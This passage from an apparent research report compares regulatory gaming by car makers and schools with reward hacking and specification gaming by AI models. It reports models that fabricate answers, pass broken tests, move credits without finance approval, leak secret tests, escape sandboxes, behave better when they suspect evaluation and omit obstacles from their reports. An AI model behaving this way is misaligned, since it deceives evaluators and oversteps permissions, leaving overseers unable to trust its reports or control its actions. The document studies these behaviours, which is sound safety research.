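In the log test, safety training may have given the model better reasons for behaving well, or it may have taught it not to write its reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. Counting remarks about graders is therefore a poor measure of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a model can reason about a grader and then ignore it, or follow the grader's preferences without mentioning it.

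Models' internal activity provides limited evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the written reasoning didn't mention grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered the training reward. This is stronger causal evidence than a transcript provides, but awareness of a grader doesn't show that a model sides with it against users.

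### When the designer permits the hack

A designer can change what a model learns from reward hacking without changing the reward. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, which companies use to train their products. According to Højmark and colleagues, rewarding models for behaviour the designers didn't intend led to misaligned behaviour on unrelated prompts. Telling the model during training that the hack was permitted, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this wider misalignment.

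Suppose an honest solution to a programming task scores 6 and an exploit scores 10. The exploit is the best response whether or not the prompt permits it, so a pure best-response model predicts the same behavior in both cases. The model doesn't distinguish breaking an instruction from following one, and it makes no prediction about unrelated prompts, where training gave no reward.

The behavioral selection model can account for inoculation prompting, in which the designer permits the exploit during training. When the designer's instructions forbid the exploit, a policy that follows them scores 6 and a policy that tracks the score gets 10, so training favours the score-tracker. When the designer permits the exploit, both policies score 10 and training no longer favours the score-tracker. Redwood Research notes more generally that inoculation prompting can bring aligned motives close to the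 highest score.

Højmark and colleagues describe the effect of permission as partial. They cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues reporting that common interventions of this kind can hide misalignment that particular contexts then trigger. Inoculation also doesn't remove the exploit, so the designer still needs another way to get honest solutions.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same evaluations on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour, despite all the metagaming. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare during the part of training they studied. Their result suggests that reasoning about graders doesn't by itself cause the wider misalignment, but it gives little evidence about what happens when a model hacks often and earns reward for it.

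### Language models as players in stated games

In another kind of experiment, researchers describe a game to a language model and ask it to play. The model isn't trained on the game, so selection can't explain good play. The model has to work out a response from the prompt.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* gave three models the roles of user, developer and regulator. Their play didn't always match the game-theoretic predictions. When users trusted AI fully, the other two players became more likely to behave well. A purely self-interested developer would have the opposite incentive, because unconditional trust brings in the same revenue whether or not the developer pays for safety. The models may have been following a norm of responding to trust with good behavior, which is common in the human writing they learned from. The experiment can't separate the influence of this norm from other effects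 of training.

*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a fourth player, a commentariat that investigates developers' claims. Its prompt gives the developer a choice between moving quickly while "accepting some risks" and taking "a cautious approach". This wording could influence a language model's choice independently of the payoffs. Researchers can test for this by renaming the options and keeping the payoffs the same, since a best responder would play as before.

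Theorists have started to build this dependence on wording into leader–follower models. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), the follower draws its action from a probability distribution instead of maximizing a known payoff. The distribution depends on the leader's message, a reasoning prompt and what the follower learned in training. The message can be ordinary text, such as a fraudulent email.

To compare such players, researchers need a measure of how far a response falls short. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) uses follower regret, the gap between the best payoff the follower could get against the leader's policy and the payoff it does get:

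$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi'} J_F(\pi_L, \pi') - J_F(\pi_L, \pi_F).$$

J_F is the follower's expected payoff, π_L and π_F are the leader's and follower's policies, and π′ ranges over a restricted set of policies the follower could have used.

In Stackelberg's own game, the leader makes 6 units and the follower's best response is 3, which earns it 9. If the follower makes 2 or 4 units instead, it earns 8, so its regret is 1 either way. But the leader, who expected 18, gets 24 if the follower makes 2 and 12 if it makes 4. A nearly optimal follower can therefore leave the leader with a third less than it expected. The framework's theory doesn't bound this loss, which would need a further argument. Anyone using language models to forecast how firms will react to a regulation should report the effect on the leader as well as the follower's regret.

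### When best response is a fair approximation

On the tasks a policy was trained on, the approximation is good if training found a behaviour that scores clearly higher than the alternatives. The designer then doesn't need to know the policy's motives. The coin agent, for example, acted as a best responder until the coin was moved.

The best-response approximation can extend to situations a reward-seeking model never trained on, but the designer has to use the reward the model expects instead of the actual one. Under the same real conditions, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% or 9% of the time, depending on what it believed was rewarded. A model that misjudges its grader will best-respond to the wrong objective. If it concludes that nobody is grading, the theory makes no prediction, because the model has no score to maximize.

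The approximation is weakest for behaviour that training never scored and for games that exist only in a prompt. In these cases, many responses are tied on reward, and habits, wording and permission can decide between them. A designer can reduce the number of ties before release by varying the training tasks. The designer can also fine-tune copies of the model on opposite beliefs about the grader to see how much of its good behaviour depends on those beliefs.

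## Gaming observed in frontier models and their benchmarks

Outsiders rarely see how developers train their strongest models, so most public evidence about gaming comes from tests of finished models. An evaluator gives the model a task with a loophole and counts how often the model uses it. Researchers call exploiting the loophole specification gaming or, more loosely, reward hacking.

### Loopholes in ordinary tasks

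In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such settings and tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in them. The table groups two coding settings together and does the same for two multiple-choice settings.

| Task | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Help customers, then send each a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones |
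| Complete several assignments, one of which is an empty file | Making up an answer for the empty file |
| Tell a user which emails to read | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Record confirmed sales, too few to reach a quota | Reaching the quota with an invalid sale |
| Write a program that passes a set of tests, one of them wrong | Passing the wrong test as well |
| Answer a question after reading that a wrong or harmful option scores best | Choosing that option |

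Every frontier model gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7 once opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

The customer-service rate is the share of angry customers for whom the model leaves out the link, minus the same share for friendly customers. A model that leaves it out for 30% of angry customers and 10% of friendly ones gets a rate of 20%. The subtraction removes omissions unrelated to the customer's mood, but negative differences count as zero, so a model that omits links at random can still get a small positive rate.

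Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models, each before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed more in every pair, with increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the data-entry task to fake anything. The comparison also can't show whether training rewarded the exploits themselves or produced a general style of reasoning that happens to find them.

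Allowing more reasoning had a weaker effect on gaming. All six models tested gamed more overall at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlap for three of them, and each model gamed less with more effort in at least one setting.

Instructions reduced gaming unevenly. When the prompt told models to skip any assignment they could not do, fabrication in the data-entry task fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Forbidding the specific exploit nearly eliminated gaming in the sales task but had much less effect in the coding tasks. A developer also has to think of an exploit before forbidding it, which was the weakness of the penalty on reopened tickets.

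### Breaking an instruction to finish the job

In those settings, arguably, nobody had ruled the loophole out in many cases. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko) tests what happens when a written policy does rule it out. In one of its seven tasks, a cloud service is 500 credits short and will soon slow down. The agent is allowed to scale services back or request an extension. It is also able to take credits from another team, but doing so requires finance approval, which it doesn't have.

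Ten models attempted each task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 1,680 runs, and took the shortcut in 86 of them (5.1%). Two Gemini models took it in 57 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, so some of the 86 runs may not have broken instructions, but the reported differences between versions imply that excluding those two would barely change the rate.

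Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Vague policy wording raised it by 4.8 points, and calling the task critical had no comparable effect. The models usually tried the official route first and took the shortcut after that route stalled. When the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 moved the credits and noted that finance could reconcile them later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

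When the official route was closed, models completed only 12% of tasks, whereas a follower that maximized task completion would have taken the shortcut nearly every time. Best response to "finish the task" is therefore a poor description of most of these models, though it fits the two Gemini models better. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most violations, those two took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. The figure dropped to 4 of 18 when the researchers let the agent file a report about the obstacle and counted that as completion. It also dropped to 4 of 18 when they reminded the agent of the policy without changing how the task was scored. The samples are small, but a change in payoffs can't be the whole explanation for these drops.

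### One set of runs, three measurements

Gaming also makes measurements of a model's abilities less reliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the task's secret tests.

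| How a run with cheating counts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

For example, suppose that on tasks of a certain length the model succeeds honestly in 3 runs out of 10, cheats in 4 and fails in 3. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR drops the runs with cheating, the rate is 3 out of 6, or 50%. Depending on the rule, the same runs therefore put the horizon below this length, above it or right at it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is an extrapolation far past the longest of them.

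METR wants to know how often the model would succeed if it could not cheat. In the example, that is somewhere between 30% and 70%. Dropping the cheating runs assumes that, without cheating, they would have succeeded as often as the rest. If GPT-5.6 Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, as the models in *Instrumental Choices* tended to, most of those runs would have failed and 11.3 hours is closer to the truth. If it cheated because cheating was quicker, 11.3 hours is too low. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

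Counting cheating as failure can discourage only the cheating that METR is able to detect. Undetected cheating would raise a model's measured result by roughly the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours. METR's position was also weak because OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, though METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions.

### Benchmarks that developers respond to

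The operator of a public benchmark commits to a scoring method, which developers see before they release a model. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn their votes into scores. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few companies test several versions privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred, and Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that corresponds to winning roughly 64% of votes.

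Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, with the leaderboard as the proxy. If ten versions are equally good and chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. The paper's own submissions to the real site confirmed that identical or nearly identical models can gain this way. If the versions do differ, some of the gain is real, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much. The operator had committed to a method for turning votes into scores, but not to publishing every score. Publishing them all would remove the advantage.

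Coding benchmarks fail differently because their problems circulate online and may end up in training data without any developer intending it, and because some of their automated tests reject correct programs. Developers have withdrawn benchmarks after finding these faults. Near the top of a faulty benchmark, a higher score is evidence of gaming rather than skill. For example, if 10 problems out of 100 have tests that no correct program can pass, an honest solver can score at most 90, so a score of 95 means that the model passed at least 5 of those tests with wrong answers, either from memory or by reading the tests.

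Newer benchmarks also have loopholes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a flawed Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that metered only one function. The model did an unusual amount of its work outside that function.

### The same model on different tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reviews cybersecurity evaluations in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking within set limits. All five models sometimes went outside those limits. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed cases. More capable models did not cheat more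 often, and AISI attributes the differences largely to how each developer trains its models. As in *Instrumental Choices*, the worst case occurred when the model had no legitimate way to succeed. A faulty setup had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The Decoder mentions a similar case, in which OpenAI models working on a benchmark tried to hack the AI company Hugging Face.

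The security firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward-hacking rate, 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where most tasks can be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

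| Model | Test | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | *Instrumental Choices* | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's cyber tasks | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's weakened sandbox | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan's scenarios | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | peralice's benchmark, still in progress | about 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Gray Swan's scenarios | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | peralice's benchmark, still in progress | about 10% |

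Model rankings vary somewhat less across tests than the measured rates do. Gemini models ranked worst in both *Instrumental Choices* and Gray Swan's test, and Grok models were at or near the top in the two comparisons that included them.

These figures don't estimate how often a model games in everyday use, because the testers chose tasks with loopholes. OpenAI has tried to get closer by having a new model answer real requests originally sent to earlier models. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, while the same model cheated in 12.6% of AISI's runs. The two measures count different things, but much of the gap could arise because ordinary tasks offer fewer loopholes. For example, a model that uses 10% of the loopholes it meets, and meets one in every 40 tasks, would game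 in 0.25% of tasks. No published test measures how often models meet loopholes in everyday use.

### Awareness of the grader, and low scores

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests and known faults, Anthropic reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, some of it unwritten. The earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview covers unwritten awareness of graders in training transcripts. In one example from that card, related by akulakov, a readout of the model's internal activity mentioned what the grader probably checked, but the written reasoning did not. akulakov takes this as a sign that written reasoning is a product of training and does not reveal what happens inside the model. Asking the model works no better, since models that AISI asked about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time.

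This makes the falling rates of late 2026 hard to interpret. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and more often leaves out known obstacles when reporting on its work. METR had anticipated this difficulty. It took GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour, and said a successor that showed much less cheating might worry it more.

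peralice tried a direct check on one task with an obvious loophole. After the addition of a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave, like the policy reminder that restrained the Gemini models, so the drop doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. It does mean that a low rate in a recognizable test may not carry over to ordinary work.

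These observations also don't settle why a model games a task. In *Instrumental Choices*, models took a permitted shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help with the task, so they were not simply using whatever tool was available. But a model would produce the same result whether it was calculating what the grader rewards or habitually trying the next thing that works when the official tool fails. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and outside evaluators seldom have enough access to a company's model to do this.

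## Field studies of regulated firms

A company's motives are easier to identify than an AI system's. Companies want profit, and economists can use fuel, sales and inspection records to check how firms behaved once a measured target affected that profit. Laboratory experiments and theory supplement these field data, mainly on the ratchet effect.

### Preparing a car for its test

In 2007, the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. No manufacturer met it at the time. The limit became law in 2009, and enforcement began in 2012. If manufacturers had all left their cars unchanged, they would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also tied their car taxes to emissions.

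These rules all relied on one laboratory test, in which a professional driver took a car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2019) use media and industry accounts to describe how manufacturers prepared for it. Manufacturers paid the outside facilities that ran the tests, and the procedure did not expressly forbid modified cars. Manufacturers removed optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks, taped over seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres.

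Reynaert and Sallee measured the effect with records from Travelcard, a Dutch company whose cards drivers use to pay for fuel. The company records the litres bought at each visit, and drivers type in their odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million visits by 266,000 drivers. Litres divided by distance gives a car's consumption on the road, which they compared with its official rating:

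$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{consumption on the road} - \text{official consumption}}{\text{official consumption}}.$$

A car rated at 4 litres per 100 km that uses 6 on the road has a gap of 50% between official and actual fuel consumption. The gap averaged about 12% for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55% for cars released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres for cars released in 2006 to less than 4 for those released in 2014, but consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 to 5.9 after 2008. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the improvement in official ratings since the policy began was false.

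The timing suggests that the rules caused this. Manufacturers had already used the same test for about a decade to advertise their cars, and the gap was fairly stable until money depended on the result. It then widened for each of the ten brands with the most data. The rise is still 34 to 46 percentage points after adjusting for the car model, fuel type, time of year, distance driven or the car's age.

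The study has no comparison group, because the limit affected every manufacturer and they knew about it years ahead. Reynaert and Sallee therefore call their evidence suggestive, but add that they cannot think of a plausible alternative explanation. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which would bias the trend only if company drivers' habits changed differently from other people's. The ICCT (2016), a research organisation that studies transport emissions, found a similar rise in the gap, from 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2015, in data on about 1 million vehicles. In 2015 the gap was 40% for private cars and 45% for company cars. The ICCT's data include the Travelcard records, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

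The gap widened by similar amounts across car models. The limit applies to a manufacturer's average, so every model's rating counts, and a trick that works on one test car costs little to repeat on others. As the multitask model predicts, measured quality improved more than unmeasured quality. Still, about a third of the official improvement was real, although some of that might have happened without the rules.

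Buyers may have gained from the gaming. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a manufacturer that cuts its average rating by 5% honestly, by selling more of its efficient models, has to change its prices so much that the median price rises by €1,860. Gaming avoids most of this increase, and buyers gain more from the lower prices than they lose by trusting a false rating. If buyers already undervalue fuel savings, however, gaming leaves them worse off. Reynaert and Sallee put the climate cost of gaming at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. They also find that the policy roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming when its rivals are honest.

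A regulator therefore can't count on customers to expose gaming that harms other people. Users of an AI model might likewise not expose gaming of a safety requirement that makes the model slower or more expensive and mainly protects people who don't use it.

### Defeat devices

Taping over a car's seams for a laboratory test improves only the test car, whereas a defeat device is software in the cars customers buy that changes how they run when it detects a test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing such software in its diesel cars. The cars ran their full pollution controls during tests and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

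Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Repeating the official test would never have exposed it, because the software would have recognized the test every time. A larger sample helps only when a test result is noisy, whereas a defeat device makes the result consistently wrong, so finding it takes a measurement that the software does not recognize as a test.

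The campaign group Transport & Environment reports evidence that some cars also detect tests of fuel economy and carbon dioxide. But it attributes most of the growing gap between test and road results to the test's loose rules. It estimates that manufacturers' use of these rules accounted for 5 percentage points of the gap in 2002, 15 in 2010 and 24 in 2014. Technology that works better in the test than on the road added about 3 points. Preparing cars for the test in lawful or tolerated ways therefore probably distorted the carbon dioxide figures far more than secret software did.

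US regulators forced Volkswagen to take the offending cars off the market quickly. Reynaert and Sallee doubt that the regulators could have done this if most new cars had been affected, and they suspect that European manufacturers felt safer gaming because their competitors did it too. This is a form of the time inconsistency problem. A regulator can credibly threaten to withdraw one company's product, but the threat is less credible against a whole industry that customers depend on. If all the leading AI developers neglected the same safeguard, a regulator would face the same difficulty.

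### Gathering at a threshold

Many rules set different requirements above and below a threshold. Japan's fuel-economy targets, for example, get easier in steps as cars get heavier. Suppose cars under 1,300 kg must travel 16 km per litre, and cars of 1,300 kg or more must travel 14. A 1,250 kg car that travels 15 km per litre misses its target. If the manufacturer adds 50 kg, the car might travel only 14.7 km per litre, but it would meet its new target.

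Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, used bunching analysis to look for this response. If manufacturers ignore the thresholds, car weights should form a fairly smooth distribution. Researchers estimate that smooth curve and compare it with the actual number of cars near each threshold. If the curve predicts 200 cars in the band just above 1,300 kg and there are 500, manufacturers probably moved about 300 cars into the band. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made 10% of Japanese vehicles an average of 110 kg heavier in response to the rule.

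This design supports a stronger causal claim than the study of European ratings does, because a general taste for heavier cars would shift the whole distribution but would not make cars cluster just past the points where the requirement drops.

The cost of this response is less certain. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. Ito and Sallee estimated the loss at about $1 billion a year in their September 2014 paper, but at $686 million in a January 2014 draft.

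Ito and Sallee also studied a subsidy that Japan introduced in 2009 for each car model that beat its weight-based target. A manufacturer could qualify by improving fuel economy or by adding weight, so its changes between 2008 and 2012 reveal which was cheaper. High (2018) reports in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* that they used these changes to compare three policies. The weight-based standard cost twice as much as a single standard for all cars with tradable credits, which let a manufacturer that misses the target pay one that beats it. Without trading, the single standard was the most expensive of the three, because it requires large, costly improvements to heavy cars.

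Some thresholds distort behaviour less. Ito and Sallee cite a study in which US livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit. Another found that firms moved to counties with laxer air-pollution rules, but found no evidence that they stayed small to qualify for an exemption. In theory, the distortion is larger when firms can more easily change the attribute the rule uses.

For AI, the closest equivalent is a threshold on the computing power used in training, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. A developer near the threshold could stop training early or shift computation to stages that the rule doesn't count. It is hard to tell from bunching analysis whether developers do this, because the method needs many products and there are few frontier models. A regulator could instead ask developers near the threshold to explain their training decisions.

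### Why random inspections achieved less

The state pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, worked with researchers on an experiment with 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's project summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. In the paper of the same name, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that they doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

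In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking pollution standards, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters. Inspections and citations are the usual administrative measures of success, and here they were a proxy for cleaner air. The experiment increased them without much effect on pollution.

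Duflo and colleagues explain this with a model fitted to 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator. The costs of regulation fall largely on extreme polluters, so an inspection matters most when it reaches one of them. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The average extra inspection cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter. In the study's simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

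For example, suppose that 5 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, that inspectors can make 20 visits, and that only extreme polluters pay a large penalty, of 100. Cleaning up costs an extreme polluter 30. If visits are random, it has a 20% chance of being inspected and expects to pay 20, so it keeps polluting. If inspectors know enough to include 3 of the 5 extreme polluters in their 20 visits, each of the 5 has a 60% chance of being inspected and expects to pay 60, so it cleans up. Targeting changes what the worst plants do without adding visits.

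This is consistent with the theory in which a leader gains by committing to random choices, because the leader in that theory chooses the odds and would set them higher for more dangerous plants. Equal odds ignore what the inspectors know. The experiment showed only that extra random visits had little effect. The threefold advantage of targeting comes from the fitted model and depends on how well that model predicts plants' reactions.

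Discretion also had limits in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues judge that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An inspector with no information could do no better than choosing firms at random. Discretion can also permit favouritism, which is one reason to prefer a fixed schedule.

Because there are only a few leading AI developers, targeting matters more within a company than in choosing which company to inspect. Outside testers have limited time and have to choose among many models, uses and safeguards. A rule requiring the same number of tests for each would be easy to verify but would repeat the mistake of the random visits.

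### Measured ratchet effects

The best field evidence on the ratchet effect comes from schools. North Carolina paid teachers a bonus if their school met a goal for improving test scores, and the goal depended on the same pupils' earlier scores. A school that raised scores this year therefore made next year's goal harder.

The strength of this disincentive depends on which grades a school teaches. Suppose each pupil's goal is last year's score plus 5 points, and a school raises its fifth-graders' scores by an extra 3. If it also teaches sixth grade, its own goal for those pupils rises by 3 points. If it ends at fifth grade, the pupils leave and another school inherits the harder goal. Schools that keep pupils longer should therefore hold back more.

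Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used this variation to test for ratchet effects and found compelling evidence of them. The triple-differences method measures how the gap between two groups changes, then subtracts the corresponding change in another comparison to remove trends that the scheme did not cause. Schools held back mainly by reducing effort and, to a lesser extent, by reassigning teachers.

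Teachers still responded to the bonus with real work. *Teacher Performance and Accountability Incentives* (Macartney, McMillan and Petronijevic, 2018) found that the same teacher improved pupils' scores by more when the state strengthened the incentives. Greater effort also raised pupils' later scores, which suggests they learned something lasting. Both studies measure test scores, so they can't show whether teachers neglected curiosity or creative thinking.

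In laboratory experiments by Charness and colleagues, competition for workers protected against the ratchet effect whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) studies competition between regulated firms, using theory and numerical examples. In its model, a regulator announces a standard, firms invest in making compliance cheaper, and the regulator may then revise the standard before the firms compete for customers.

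| Market | Can the regulator commit? | Innovation | Share of the possible gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Yes | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm | No | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms | Yes | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms | No | 0.08 | 99% |

A single firm that expects its innovation to bring a stricter standard does not innovate at all. With two firms, each has a reason to innovate even without commitment, because the stricter standard would impose extra costs on its rival. A firm that held back could be left with the more expensive way to comply.

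This works only if a firm can keep its methods to itself. In Puller's example, once 80% of one firm's technology spills over to the other, neither innovates. AI safety researchers publish many of their methods, and rivals can adopt them. Publication helps safety in other ways, but it weakens a developer's reason to welcome a stricter standard.

Puller gives examples from real industries but no estimates. Analysts have claimed that US carmakers delayed emissions standards in the 1970s by deliberately slowing their own innovation. Whirlpool, by contrast, designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules. The oil company Unocal gave California's air regulator research on cleaner petrol in 1991 without mentioning its pending patents. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with those patents, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from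 refiners that infringed its patent. Developers who help write AI standards could have a similar interest in requiring what they already do.

### From car makers to AI

AI developers are companies that face measured requirements, so these findings apply to them fairly directly. They can be expected to prepare for known tests, adjust whatever attribute a threshold uses, and hold back if good results bring costly requirements that their rivals can avoid. The size of these effects is harder to extrapolate. Fuel consumption has an agreed unit, so researchers could calculate how far test results were from actual consumption. Nobody has an equivalent measure of model safety, so a similar gap could grow unmeasured. Benchmarks also change within months, whereas car makers had many years to learn one test.

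These findings apply to AI systems only by analogy. A car maker sought profit both before and after the emissions rule, so the rule changed its behaviour but not its objective. That stability lets economists estimate a firm's costs from past choices and predict its reaction to a new rule. Training changes an AI system's objective, if it has one, along with its behaviour, so estimates from one version may not hold for the next. For example, a developer that penalizes a model for gaming may remove the tendency, or may teach the model to game only when nobody would notice.

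Of these effects, the ratchet effect is the least likely to transfer to AI systems. Schools hold back because good results this year would raise next year's goal. A policy that is scored one episode at a time in training has no such reason to hold back, unless it has preferences about what happens to it after the episode. Sandbagging tests check for such preferences.

Defeat devices are a better guide to AI systems, because they require only that behaviour depends on recognizing a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that dependence into the software, but training could produce it without anyone intending it. Either way, the remedy is to compare behaviour in the test with behaviour in ordinary use. Reynaert and Sallee could do this because a fuel-card company with no stake in the ratings had kept the records. For AI, the equivalent records are logs of what people ask models to do and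 what the models then do, and the developers hold them.

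## How commitments about AI have held in practice

Studies of car makers and schools show how followers respond to a rule, but they rarely show what a leader does when keeping its word goes against its interests. AI companies and governments have made many promises about safety since 2023, and by late 2026 several had been tested.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) called it a public commitment but also wrote that it would evolve over time. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, perhaps the most notable promise was to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to scale outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

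By then the company had already relaxed several smaller promises.

| Date | Earlier promise | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Repeat full tests after three months of improvements to a model | Six months | The short interval led to rushed testing |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Dropped | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
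| May 2025 | Protect models from theft by insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | All sophisticated insiders excluded | Few employees could steal a model, and theft matters little to the risks in question |

The first change came after a round of tests had finished three days late, and the last came in the same month that Anthropic first applied this security standard to a model. Time inconsistency would produce this timing, because a promise becomes burdensome when it has to be carried out. Honest learning would too, because a company learns most about a requirement when it first tries to meet it.

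In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge to pause with narrower promises, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out in an appendix on competitors. If the company has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparably capable model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make the same argument, Anthropic will delay its model until it matches their safeguards. In other situations, the appendix does not require a delay. A three-month lead over a rival that keeps working would therefore require a delay of at most three months. The fourth revision since then, from July 2026, keeps the appendix.

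Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite:

1. The company often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which rules out a strong argument that the risk is low but does not show that it is high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available when it ended.
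2. Governments had moved slowly on safety and given priority to competitiveness.
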